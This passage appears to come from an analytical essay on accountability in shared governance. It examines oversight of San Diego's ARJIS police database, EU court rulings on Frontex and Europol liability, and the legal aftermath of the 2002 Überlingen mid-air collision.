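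Oakland's council corrected its mistake better than SANDAG's board did. In March 2014, after 149 people asked to speak at one meeting, the council restricted the project to the port and cut off 40 traffic cameras. SANDAG's board considered its own reforms that year. Nine of the 15 votes on its Public Safety Committee then belonged to unelected officials, mostly from law enforcement. A review led by Mary Sessom, the mayor of Lemon Grove, recommended giving elected politicians a six-to-five majority and requiring the board to approve every federal grant application ARJIS made. The board accepted the rule on grants, but after the police chiefs asked for "an equal voice at the table", it split the committee's votes six to six.

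It is odd for the users of a system to have half the votes on the committee that supervises them, though the chiefs had a reasonable case, since they understood the technology better than most councillors. The rule on grants also has a gap. If a deadline is too close for the committees to review an application, the current policy lets SANDAG's chief executive decide whether to apply, on the recommendation of the Public Safety Committee's chair. The full committee and the board hear about it once the money has arrived.

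### How two regions gave up face recognition

California's legislature ended the San Diego experiment in 2019 by passing A.B. 1215, which barred police from using face recognition with cameras that officers wear or carry. That October EFF (2019) wrote to SANDAG, arguing that ARJIS had to comply because it was a joint powers authority formed by agencies the law covered. SANDAG suspended the tool at the end of the year. The state law could bind all of ARJIS's Californian members at once, whereas San Francisco's ban did not apply to the regional fusion centre. But the state law was only a three-year moratorium, and it lapsed at the start of 2023.

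Police around Washington, DC, had a similar system under the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, another regional planning body. The Washington Post revealed the little-known system in November 2020, after court papers showed that police had used it to identify a man accused of assaulting an officer at a protest near the White House. The newspaper reported that 14 local and federal agencies had access and that officers had run more than 12,000 searches since 2019. In early 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using face recognition without its prior approval. The council of governments ended the system by 1 July, when the law took effect.

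Virginia had no authority over the police of Maryland or the District of Columbia, let alone the federal agencies. But Virginian police forces were important members and the system was still a pilot, so closing it was probably easier than rebuilding it without them. A legislature that controlled only some of the members could therefore end the service for all of them, because it had direct legal power over those police forces and did not have to win a vote on the joint body's board.

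### What the border agencies may search for

ARJIS could drop face recognition and carry on much as before, but the argument about immigration is harder to settle because it concerns the main database. Under a 2017 law, S.B. 54, California limits the help that local police can give to immigration enforcement. An older law forbids them to share licence plate reader data with federal agencies. Neither law explicitly rules out CBP's contract, and local and federal officers both handle many crimes at the border, such as drug smuggling. Critics say the contract defeats the purpose of the 2017 law. A police stop for an expired car registration is recorded in ARJIS, where a federal agent can find it.

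In 2019, ARJIS removed immigration records, deleted search terms such as "illegal alien" and required users to enter a valid reason for each search, such as a case number. It also added a warning to the login screen that forbids the use of "non-criminal history information" for immigration enforcement. The warning doesn't mention criminal history, which can include arrests for minor offences that never led to a conviction.

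CBP had more than 200 active users of the database in 2023, the most of any of the 51 agencies with access at the time. A CBP spokesperson told KPBS in 2026 that its agents use ARJIS in the vast majority of their criminal cases and would face significant delays without it. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether agents also use it for immigration enforcement.

Requiring a reason for each search is useful only if somebody checks the reasons. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) describes an example from Riverside County, north of San Diego. Officers there had to type in a purpose when they searched licence plate records, and they often typed "HSI" or "CBP", the initials of federal agencies. Outsiders discovered the cooperation when they read the log.

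### The audits that SANDAG does not run

Nobody outside CBP can readily check its use of ARJIS in the same way. SANDAG told KPBS in January 2026 that it had no authority to run independent audits. An audit happens only if the agency using the system or the California Department of Justice requests one. CBP last requested one in 2017, and SANDAG would not release the results without CBP's approval. In 2023, Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, called such arrangements "an honor system". Local police have the same difficulty. When a county supervisor asked in 2021 how the sheriff's department would learn that another agency had misused its data, Bill Gore, then the sheriff, replied: "Sometimes you might not."

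The January 2026 report led SANDAG's directors to question Ray in public. Alysson Snow, the mayor of Lemon Grove, asked if anyone had looked at how often each agency searched the database, or whether there had been any spikes. Ray said no. Vivian Moreno, a San Diego councillor, wanted to cancel the federal contracts, while other directors worried about the effect on public safety. Some also doubted that Homeland Security Investigations could keep the data from the rest of ICE, since the government had moved thousands of the unit's agents to routine immigration work. The board asked its lawyers for a report with options.

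Alfaro (2026) reported in *County supervisor sounds off against potential ICE access to regional police database* that by March the county supervisor Paloma Aguirre was calling on the board to bar ICE, though she did not object to CBP's contract. Bill Wells, the mayor of El Cajon, dismissed this as political signalling and said he had received "assurances after assurances" that ICE could not use the data. SANDAG pointed to a new state law, S.B. 580, which required California's attorney general to issue guidance by July on keeping police databases out of immigration enforcement. It said the guidance would help make its audit procedures "even stronger", though those procedures did not let it start an audit. ICE did not comment.

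SANDAG seems to have more power over the ban on audits than its staff suggested. Ray told the board that the ban was in the joint powers agreement that governs ARJIS. If so, the board may be able to remove it by a vote, because under SANDAG's own policy a board policy overrides the agreement wherever the two conflict. A SANDAG spokesperson said instead that the ban was in the user agreement. The board probably cannot rewrite a signed contract by itself, but it can refuse to renew one until the agency accepts audits. Aguirre's office said that the agreement giving ICE access would expire on 30 June 2026, which gave the board an opportunity to require them.

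Nobody independently checked CBP's searches for more than eight years. That was a failure, even though no one has shown that CBP or ICE broke the rules. The board could have required a check, and KPBS's 2023 report gave it good reason to. Its members answer to the city councils that appoint them and to their own voters, so this is not a case of dilution. The California Department of Justice, headed by the elected attorney general, could also have asked for an audit.

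A single police force can make the same mistake. Chula Vista's police gave their own licence plate data to the Border Patrol and ICE investigators for years until The San Diego Union-Tribune exposed it in 2020, and the police chief said she had not known. Still, the joint structure probably makes the gap in ARJIS harder to close. It would be hard to justify auditing federal users without also auditing the local police, whose chiefs have their own committee and a share of the votes on the one above it.

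A city can more easily act alone on equipment it controls. In November 2026 San Diego's city council voted to remove the city's own licence plate cameras and smart streetlights, after several members had changed their minds (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*). Mayor Todd Gloria decided not to fight the decision, according to Voice of San Diego's *Gloria Won’t Veto Flock Contract Cancellation* (2026). The council did not need the county, the other 17 cities or the police chiefs to agree.

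## Frontex and Europol: who pays when a joint European agency causes harm

The argument in San Diego is about whether anyone can check what the members do with shared records. European Union courts have dealt with a later stage, when someone claims that a joint body has harmed them and the agency and the state each blame the other. The cases concern Frontex, which helps member states guard the EU's external borders and deport people, and Europol, which helps their police forces investigate serious crime. Both work closely with national officers, so a person who is harmed often cannot tell who made the mistake.

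EU law makes it easier to claim compensation from Europol than from Frontex. If Europol or a state unlawfully uses someone's personal data in a case they are working on together, that person can claim full compensation from Europol without knowing which of them was at fault. But someone Greece puts on a flight coordinated by Frontex must prove what Frontex itself did wrong.

### Who runs the agencies and who watches them

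Each EU country that takes part in Frontex has one vote on its management board, and the European Commission has two. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the passport-free Schengen area but not to the EU, sit on the board with limited voting rights. On Europol's board, the Commission and each member state have one vote, except Denmark, which has opted out of much EU police cooperation and only observes.

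Europol's staff analyse data and cannot arrest anyone, whereas Frontex sends officers into the field. When a state asks for help, Frontex's executive director agrees an operational plan with it that binds everybody involved. Frontex then sends its own officers and others lent by member states. These teams take instructions from the host state, usually with its officers present. Under the 2016 rules, the host state also had to pay for damage that a team member caused, and it could seek reimbursement from the officer's home state if the officer had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately. Frontex had to pay for damage caused by its own departments and staff. Its coordinating officer also had to monitor respect for fundamental rights in the field, and its executive director had to suspend or stop funding an operation if violations were serious or likely to persist.

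Both agencies have the permanent overseers that American fusion centres lack. The European Parliament votes on their budgets and can question their directors, and a joint group of European and national parliamentarians scrutinises Europol. The European Data Protection Supervisor can order either agency to stop using data or to delete it. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigates serious misconduct by the agencies' staff.

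These overseers have sometimes imposed consequences. Fabrice Leggeri, Frontex's executive director, resigned in April 2022 after OLAF investigated how the agency dealt with reports of pushbacks, in which border guards force people back across a border without hearing their asylum claims. That October, Parliament refused to approve the agency's accounts for 2020. The data protection supervisor had less success with Europol. In January 2022 it ordered the agency to delete old data about people with no established link to crime, but a few months later the EU's legislators changed Europol's rules. The supervisor complained that the change made the practice legal retrospectively.

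None of these overseers can award money to an injured person. For that, the person has to go to court.

### Three things to prove, and several courts

Claims against EU agencies go to the General Court, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. A claimant must establish three things, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025) sets out:

1. The agency committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals.
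2. The claimant suffered actual damage.
3. The breach caused the damage directly.

If any of these conditions is missing, the claim fails. The judges may examine them in any order and stop at the first that is missing, so they can dismiss a case without considering whether the agency broke the law.

The third condition is especially hard to apply to joint operations. The agency's conduct must be the "determining cause" of the harm, not just a necessary one. The Court of Justice says that judges should not read this too narrowly, but when a state chooses the passengers for a flight and an agency coordinates it, the agency can always argue that the state's choice was decisive.

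The claimant also has to go to separate courts. The EU's judges cannot decide whether Greece owes damages under Greek law, and a Greek court cannot order an EU agency to pay. The European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint against Greece but not against Frontex, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

### A family on a flight to Turkey

On 9 October 2016 a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children landed on the Greek island of Milos with other refugees. Five days later they were in a reception centre, where they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October they were sent to Turkey in a return operation that Frontex coordinated. Turkey gave them temporary papers, but the family feared it would send them back to Syria, so they went on to Erbil in Iraq.

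The family first tried Frontex's own complaints procedure. In January 2017 they wrote to the agency's fundamental rights officer, who works independently but inside the organisation. The officer accepted the complaint and sent it to Frontex's director and the Greek ombudsman, who passed it to the Greek police. The police investigated, closed the case and refused to share their report because it was confidential. The officer's final report came in October 2020, almost four years after the flight. The family objected that it did not address Frontex's role.

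They did better against Greece, which agreed to pay each of the six €12,500 (€75,000 in total), plus €1,500 for costs. The European Court of Human Rights approved the settlement in February 2023.

The family claimed about €96,000 from Frontex for financial losses and €40,000 for their suffering. The General Court dismissed the claim in September 2023. It looked only at causation and reasoned that member states alone decide whom to return and who gets asylum, while Frontex provides technical and operational support. It therefore concluded that even if Frontex had neglected its duties, the neglect had not caused the return. The court added that the host state was, in principle, solely responsible for the return flight. It attributed the costs of living in Turkey and fleeing to Iraq to the family's own choices, and their legal fees to their choice to hire a lawyer for a complaint that did not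 require one.

The main argument has some logic. Frontex had no power to overrule Greece on who deserved asylum, and it would be unfair to blame the agency for a decision it could not take. But the family made a simpler complaint, that Greece had never issued return decisions against them and Frontex should have noticed.

### What the Court of Justice decided in December 2025

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set aside most of the 2023 judgment. It held that a joint return operation may include only people against whom a state has issued a written, enforceable return decision. Frontex must therefore verify that such a decision exists for every person on the flight. This duty does not take any power away from the states, because verifying that a decision exists does not involve judging whether it is right.

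Frontex had argued that it must be able to trust what national authorities send it. The Court did not need to settle how far such trust should go, because Frontex confirmed at the hearing that Greece had not given it a list of people with return decisions before the flight. Greece had instead sent a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which doesn't show whether anyone had ordered their return.

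The Court also held that the host state and Frontex can both be liable for what happens on a return flight. Greece is liable for the teams it instructs, but Frontex has its own monitoring duties, and a failure by its staff may have contributed to the harm. The General Court should have asked whether fleeing to Iraq was a reasonable response for a frightened family with four children. Hiring a lawyer for the complaint did not automatically prevent the family from claiming the cost.

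The ruling was a significant victory for the family, but it did not establish that Frontex owes them anything. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to examine whether return decisions existed and whether a failure to check for them caused the harm. It said expressly that such a failure would not necessarily have done so.

In terms of dilution, the family's removal is a fairly easy case, because Greece could have prevented it and a court could hold Greece to account. The result changes under the kind of narrower description Thompson recommends: Frontex coordinated a flight without asking whether the passengers had return decisions. Greece could hardly answer for that failure, and on the General Court's reading no court could make Frontex answer for it either, because the agency had no duty to ask. Parliament could still have questioned the director, but that would not have helped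 the family much. The gap in accountability came from how judges had interpreted the agency's duties, and the Court of Justice closed it without changing Frontex's membership or who decides on asylum.

### Hamoudi: proving that a pushback happened

Alaa Hamoudi's difficulty came at an earlier stage, because he had to prove he had been there. Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with a group of 22 people on 28 April 2020. By his account, the police took their phones, drove them back to the beach and put them to sea, where they ended up on a life raft with no engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next afternoon. Hamoudi says a surveillance plane operated by Frontex flew over them twice. Two Frontex operations were under way in the area at the time.

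He claimed €500,000 from the agency. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative website Bellingcat and four screenshots from its videos. In December 2023 the General Court found this "manifestly insufficient" to show that he had been present. It dismissed the case without a hearing and without ordering Frontex to produce the documents he requested, including the full OLAF report and three entries in Frontex's incident database.

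In *Hamoudi v Frontex* (2025), published on the same day as the ruling on the Syrian family, the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this decision too. People in a pushback can rarely collect proof, especially after the police have taken their phones, and the authorities do not record who they are. But Frontex monitors the border and is likely to have relevant information. The Court reasoned that requiring victims to provide conclusive proof would give the agency "de facto immunity".

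A claimant needs only prima facie evidence that a pushback in which Frontex took part happened and that they were there. Such evidence supports the claim unless someone rebuts it, and a detailed, specific and consistent account can be enough. The General Court must then investigate, for example by ordering Frontex to hand over documents and by hearing the claimant. If nothing rebuts the evidence, the judges must treat the pushback as proved.

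Hamoudi's account met this standard. The Court of Justice noted that the leaked parts of the OLAF report mention collective expulsions on those dates, and that two Frontex units had found the Bellingcat article credible. Frontex had told the General Court that it knew nothing of the incident. The Court of Justice replied that an agency with those duties, running two operations in the same waters, could not simply claim ignorance.

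Under a lower standard of proof, Frontex may have to defend itself against some claims by people who were never on a raft. But meeting that standard only entitles a claimant to an investigation, and the agency can still use its flight logs and incident reports to rebut a false story. Hamoudi must still show that Frontex seriously breached its duties and that this caused him harm.

Lawyers welcomed the two rulings. Kunst (2026), in *Frontex before the EU Courts*, wrote that they exposed serious flaws in how the General Court had handled proof and causation. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* called them "a long-awaited end" to the litigation, which was premature because both cases went back to the General Court. In March 2026, Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* observed that Frontex had yet to be held liable for any involvement in pushbacks. In April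 2026, EU Law Analysis warned that accountability becomes more complicated as the EU moves border controls beyond its territory. Frontex's records will presumably help a claimant less when another country's coast guard stops the boat.

### Kočner: two phones and a leak

The Europol case began with the murder of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová, in February 2018. During the investigation, the Slovak authorities asked Europol to extract data from two mobile phones that allegedly belonged to a businessman, Marian Kočner. Europol sent back its reports and a hard disk with the encrypted data. In May 2019 Slovak newspapers published material from the phones, including transcripts of intimate conversations between Kočner and his girlfriend.

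Both Europol and the Slovak authorities had handled the data, so the leak could have come from either. Kočner had no access to either organisation's records and no realistic way of finding out which one was the source. He sued Europol for €100,000, half for the leak and half for a remark in one of Europol's reports that his name was directly linked to "so-called mafia lists".

The General Court rejected both claims in 2021. On the leak, it held that Kočner had not shown that Europol's conduct caused the damage. On appeal, Europol argued that any failure had occurred while the Slovak authorities held the investigation file. Slovakia intervened in support of Europol, so both possible sources of the leak were asking the Court to make Kočner prove which of them was responsible.

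The Court of Justice ruled for him on this point in March 2024. According to the Court's press summary, *Data processing* (2024), a claimant must show only that unlawful data processing took place during cooperation between Europol and a member state and that it caused damage. The claimant does not have to show which of the two was responsible.

The Court awarded Kočner €2,000. His claim about the mafia lists failed because he had not shown that Europol had drawn up any such lists. He also had not shown that its report had changed how newspapers described him, since some had called him a mafioso well before 2019. Joint liability did not help him with this claim, because he had not proved that the wrong occurred.

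### Why the Court read the Europol Regulation this way

Article 50 of the Europol Regulation entitles a person harmed by unlawful data processing to compensation from either Europol or the member state where the harmful event occurred. This could mean that victims must sue whichever was at fault, or that they may choose which to sue. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) accepted that the words alone allow both readings.

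The Court of Justice found the answer in the preamble to the Europol regulation. Under Recital 57, Europol and the state concerned should be jointly and severally liable because a victim may be unable to tell which of them caused the damage. The General Court had set this recital aside because a preamble is not legally binding. The Court of Justice agreed that a preamble cannot contradict the regulation's articles, but held that courts can use it to decide which of two possible meanings the legislators intended.

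The rest of the regulation supported this reading. Article 50 provides for a second stage in which Europol's management board can settle disputes over who should ultimately pay, which would be pointless if each side paid only for its own faults. Article 49, which contains the ordinary liability rule, makes an exception for itself. The Court treated this as a drafting mistake and read it as an exception for Article 50.

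### How joint and several liability works

Suppose two organisations wrong someone, causing €2,000 in damage. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share. If one was three-quarters to blame, it pays €1,500, and the victim has to pursue the other for the remaining €500. If the victim cannot prove what the other did, or cannot sue it, the victim loses that €500.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can instead collect the full €2,000 from either organisation, which must then recover the other's share itself. The rule determines who has to pursue whom for the money and who bears the loss if it cannot be recovered, but not how the cost is finally divided. Even without such a rule, compensation can come before the argument over blame, as it did for many families after the Überlingen air collision of 2002.

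The Europol rule goes further than ordinary joint and several liability, which normally applies to parties that have each done something wrong and requires the claimant to prove it. Europol argued in court that such liability applies when several bodies are responsible for the same damage, and does not make a blameless one pay. That is a fair description of the ordinary rule, but the rule would have been useless to Kočner, who could not show who was responsible. If the evidence points equally to two organisations, a claimant who must prove fault on the balance of probabilities loses against both, even when one of them is certainly to blame.

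Nexus Security's *Is Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime Transforming Responsibility* explains that, in the second stage, the management board settles disputes over the final cost by a two-thirds majority. This is a weakness because member states hold nearly all the votes and, since any of them might be in the same position next time, have a reason to leave the bill with the agency. Europol or the state involved can challenge the decision in court. Article 50 also has no default for leaks whose source is never found, whereas the Californian rule for joint authorities defaults to equal shares.

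### What the injured person has to prove

| | Frontex, after December 2025 | Europol, for unlawful data processing |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A sufficiently serious breach by Frontex of a rule protecting individuals | Unlawful data processing during cooperation between Europol and a state |
| Who did it | Frontex's own departments or staff | No need to show this |
| Harm | Actual damage; prima facie evidence is enough to show that the claimant was in a pushback | Actual damage |
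| Causal link | Between Frontex's breach and the damage | Between the unlawful processing and the damage |
| What the agency owes | Compensation for the damage its own breach caused | Compensation for the whole damage |

The Syrian family tried to apply the Europol rule to their case. They argued that because the Frontex Regulation calls border management a "shared responsibility" of the agency and the states, both were liable for everything. The Court of Justice refused to consider the argument because they had not raised it at first instance, so the question remains open. The argument would probably be hard to win, because the Court noted that joint and several liability departs from the EU's general rules. In Kočner's case, the Court also relied on a recital that used that term, which is more specific than "shared responsibility". De Coninck, who later worked on Hamoudi's appeal, argued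 in *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime* (2023) that both disputes showed an urgent need to clarify who is responsible when EU agencies and states act together. Legislators could clarify this for Frontex in a sentence or two.

If Greece and Frontex were jointly and severally liable for all of the roughly €136,000 the family claimed, and Greece's €75,000 covered the same losses, the family could seek the remaining €61,000 or so from Frontex without separating Frontex's part in the harm from Greece's. Under the present rule, the family must show what Frontex's own failure caused.

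### Should an agency pay for a state's mistake?

Europol's main objection was that it might have to pay for something a member state did. This can happen, and the second stage is only a partial remedy, because Europol may be no better able than Kočner to prove what happened inside a Slovak police station. But someone has to bear the cost when the source of a leak stays unknown. Europol and the state chose to work together, and they control who can open the files and whether the system logs it, while the victim has no control over any of this. The rule also gives Europol a reason to keep careful records, since a good access log would let it show the board that the leak came from elsewhere.

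The objection is stronger for Frontex. An agency can keep a log of a shared file, but it cannot control a Greek coast guard boat, and Hamoudi's claim is 250 times what Kočner received. Making Frontex liable for everything a host state does during a joint operation would be harsh if Frontex staff had reported the abuse and the agency's director had tried to stop it. Full liability seems more reasonable when the agency knew of the abuse and carried on, since its director has the power to withdraw. A rule could therefore make Frontex liable for the whole damage unless it shows that it used the powers it had.

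States might also take less care if they expect an EU agency to pay. Under the Europol rule, however, the victim can still sue the state in a national court, and Europol can try to recover from the state what it has paid. How much this worries a police force will depend on whether the board actually makes the state repay Europol. Kočner's case was the Court's first chance to interpret the rule, so there is little experience to draw on. The General Court's approach to Frontex had the opposite problem, because the agency has no financial incentive to check the passenger list if the host state alone is liable for a flight.

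The size of the award is a better reason for doubt. Kočner received €2,000 for the leak, 4% of what he had asked for. FRA's *CJEU Case C-755/21 P / Judgment* (2024), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, records that he had to pay his own legal costs in both courts, and those costs may well have exceeded the award. Few people would go through two rounds of litigation for that sum, and it is tiny compared with an agency budget in the hundreds of millions.

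Compensation is meant to match the harm, not to punish, so a small award is not necessarily wrong. Small awards can also add up quickly. If a shared database leaked the private messages of 10,000 people and each received €2,000, the total would be €20 million. For Frontex, the new duty to check probably matters more than any single payment. Before each joint return flight, its staff must now check that there is a written decision for every passenger. If they don't, the next family to bring a claim will find it much easier to show what the agency did wrong.

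## The Überlingen air collision: airspace control delegated across a border

Greece and Frontex each did part of the work on the flight to Turkey, whereas Germany had handed Switzerland the whole task of controlling air traffic over part of southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft directed by controllers in Zurich collided above the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev passenger jet of Russia's Bashkirian Airlines, taking 60 passengers, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots on board, flying from Bergamo to Brussels.

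Several organisations had a part in keeping the two aircraft apart. Germany was responsible for the airspace. Skyguide, a private-law company owned almost entirely by the Swiss state, ran the Zurich control centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation supervised Skyguide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set standards for collision warnings, but national regulators, manufacturers and airlines wrote their own instructions for pilots.

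### One controller and two workstations

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal bureau for investigating aircraft accidents (BFU), gives the fullest account of the night. Two controllers were on duty in Zurich. At about 11.15 pm, when traffic had thinned, one went to rest in a lounge out of earshot. Controllers had done this for years, and Skyguide's managers knew and tolerated it.

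Technicians had meanwhile started work on the centre's computers. They put the radar into a fallback mode, which switched off a visual alarm that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The remaining controller did not realise the alarm was off. The technicians also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. Neither controller had read the written instructions about the work, but the instructions did not explain how it would affect the equipment.

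Then a delayed Airbus appeared, on its way to the small airport at Friedrichshafen. To guide it in, the controller had to move back and forth between two workstations that used different radio frequencies and had radar screens set to different scales. He also lost time trying to telephone the airport. Skyguide had assigned a colleague to support him during the work, and this colleague was close by. But nobody had told the controller, who took him for another technician.

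German controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger first. Their alarm went off two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Their rules did not let them direct aircraft outside their area without consulting the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. This is a case of the problem Thompson described, in which the people who know of a danger are not the people with the power to deal with it.

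### Two contrary orders

Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system that works without help from the ground. Each aircraft's computer tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft come too close, their computers coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both on-board systems warn of nearby traffic |
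| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | The on-board systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| About 20 | The controller says the other aircraft is to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
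| 8 | The Tupolev's system orders a steeper climb |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, pointed out twice that the system was saying "climb". The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. By then the controller thought he had solved the problem and had turned his attention back to the Airbus.

Either the controller's instruction or the on-board systems would probably have prevented the collision alone. According to the BFU, the instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it would still have prevented the collision if the on-board systems had not reacted. The investigators also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed their on-board system if the controller had not spoken first.

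The crew's choice was understandable given what the rules said. ICAO's procedures described the system as an aid and left pilots to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called it a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority. The Tupolev's own manual described controllers' instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres against the system's orders. American guidance was much clearer, and the Boeing's crew had trained with it. They reacted correctly but still died, because the system protects an aircraft only if the other crew does not do the opposite of what it orders.

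Sharing authority among many regulators has a drawback. A country can require more controllers at night on its own, but it cannot decide alone how a foreign pilot will react to a warning.

The two protections were deliberately separate so that the on-board system could catch a controller's mistake, but this also meant that the controller could not see what the system had ordered. He depended on a radio report, which came 23 seconds after the order and partly overlapped with a call from the Airbus. Two safety systems that can both order people to act therefore need a fixed rule on which prevails, and everyone who might receive both orders has to know it. An alarm that only draws attention to a danger, like the one that was off in Zurich, does not create this conflict.

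### The warnings of 2001

Two Japan Airlines flights nearly collided in the same way in January 2001, after a controller in Japan mixed them up. One crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, although its on-board system had ordered a climb. The other crew also descended, as its system directed. About 100 people were injured in the last-second manoeuvre. When the Überlingen collision happened seventeen months later, ICAO still had no clear rule on whether crews should follow the controller or the on-board system.

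Skyguide had a warning of its own in May 2001, when the controller who would be on duty on the night of the collision let two aircraft get too close, also while working alone. Swiss investigators attributed the incident partly to his misjudging the distance needed. Skyguide discussed it with him for 30 minutes, kept no record of what was said, and continued to let controllers work alone at night. It added a scale bar to its radar screens to help controllers judge distances, but the bar was among the functions missing on the night of the collision.

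### What the investigators blamed

The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended despite a collision warning to climb. It also found organisational failures behind these causes. Skyguide's management had not made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and had for years tolerated controllers working alone. The rules on collision warnings were incomplete and partly contradictory.

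Skyguide's managers knew that controllers worked alone and could have stopped it, and a Swiss court later held some of them to account, so responsibility for the practice was not diluted. A purely national control centre with the same practices could have had the same accident. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

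The missing rule comes closer. ICAO could have written the rule, but no court or parliament could summon it to explain why it had not. Its member states can hold it to account because they elect its council, but many of those governments had unclear rules of their own. Still, Russia's aviation authority could have required a clearer manual for the Tupolev, so at least one identifiable body had the power to make this collision less likely.

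The bureau made 19 recommendations between October 2002 and May 2004. Ten went to the Swiss regulator, six to ICAO, two to Russia's aviation authority and one to the American aviation authority. Germany's government received none, although the collision happened in its airspace and the bureau belongs to the German transport ministry. The omission may be innocent, since even a lawful delegation would have left one controller alone in the room. A court, rather than the bureau, examined whether Germany had been entitled to hand over the task.

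### The court in Konstanz

Skyguide, Switzerland and Germany set up a joint fund for the victims' families, and many families accepted settlements before any court had divided the blame. Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany over its losses. RFE/RL's *Germany Ordered To Pay Russian Airline For 2002 Collision* (2006) put the claim at about $3.3 million and reported Germany's defence that the Swiss controllers should be liable.

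The regional court in Konstanz ruled against Germany on 27 July 2006. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported the court's finding that the task of securing the airspace had "never been effectively transferred to Switzerland". The court found that Germany had broken its own constitution by leaving the work to a private Swiss company and therefore "cannot say that it should be Skyguide's liability", as Business Recorder quoted it. In law, the controllers in Zurich had been doing Germany's job, so Germany was liable for their mistakes.

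The delegation rested on letters of agreement between the two countries' air traffic control services. BFU said these were in line with ICAO's standards, but an agreement can satisfy international aviation rules and still be too weak to transfer a state's powers. Germany had taken the more formal route of a treaty in 1960, when it agreed with five other countries to set up Eurocontrol, a joint organisation for air traffic in the upper airspace, according to a German Constitutional Court decision published in English by the University of Texas School of Law. Germany and Switzerland had also signed a treaty in October 2001 on Swiss control over German territory. It was not in force on the night of the collision, and in 2003 the Swiss parliament rejected it because it would have restricted flights to Zurich airport.

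The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, concluded that a draft law allowing the state to entrust air traffic control to private organisations would not transfer sovereign powers under Article 24 of the constitution. Using a private company was therefore not necessarily the problem. The research service's paper also considered the supervisory authority's powers of control and where such a company has its seat. Both points were awkward for Skyguide, which was based in Switzerland and answered to a regulator in Berne.

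For the airline, the ruling had much the same advantage as the Europol rule, because it could claim from one government without first working out how much of the blame was Swiss. But it had this advantage because the delegation was legally invalid. If the delegation had been valid, Germany might have been able to tell the airline to claim from Switzerland instead. Vrbaski, in *Liability of Air Navigation Service Providers*, argues that national liability law works well enough when a country controls its own airspace, but not when the service crosses a border.

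Germany appealed, then settled the case in 2013 before a higher court had decided the constitutional question. The Konstanz ruling is therefore a serious warning to governments that delegate informally, but it is not a settled precedent.

### The convictions in Switzerland

The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004. Swiss prosecutors brought their criminal case against individuals, charging eight other Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them and acquitted the rest. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth received a fine.

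The convictions show that a court can find responsible individuals even after an accident with this many contributors. This was easier because the prosecutors could concentrate on a narrow failure, the staffing and planning of one night shift in one company. Nobody faced trial for the unclear rules on collision warnings, to which dozens of governments had contributed.

### What changed afterwards

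In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey the on-board system even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. ICAO's procedures have required this since November 2003, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. In May 2004, BFU was still asking ICAO to make all its documents on the subject consistent.

Changing the software took longer. Before the collision, engineers had developed a change that would let the system reverse its orders when one crew was doing the opposite of what it was told. Eurocontrol's simulations suggested that this could have saved both aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order. Europe did not require existing airliners to have an improved version until December 2015.

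The investigators recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with extra staff to cover breaks. They also recommended that controllers get a clear indication when an alarm was unavailable, and that telephone calls switch automatically to the backup system. These changes did not require Germany to take back control of the airspace it had delegated.

Germany dealt with the constitutional problem in 2009 by amending Article 87d of its constitution to let foreign organisations approved under European law control its air traffic. Skyguide still does so over southern Germany. The amendment makes such delegation lawful but does not in itself determine who compensates the victims of a mistake. The 2026 case note *Republic of Austria v. Austrian Airlines AG (Case C-408/24)* reports that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that European airspace law protects airlines'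 economic rights after a different kind of failure, when a provider does not deliver its services.

### Is aviation a success of shared governance?

Überlingen is arguably an unfair example, because aviation is among the best cases for shared governance. Aircraft cross several countries' airspace in an afternoon, and passengers rarely have reason to think about who is guiding them. The failures of 2002 were specific, and states fixed the most dangerous one without giving up shared control.

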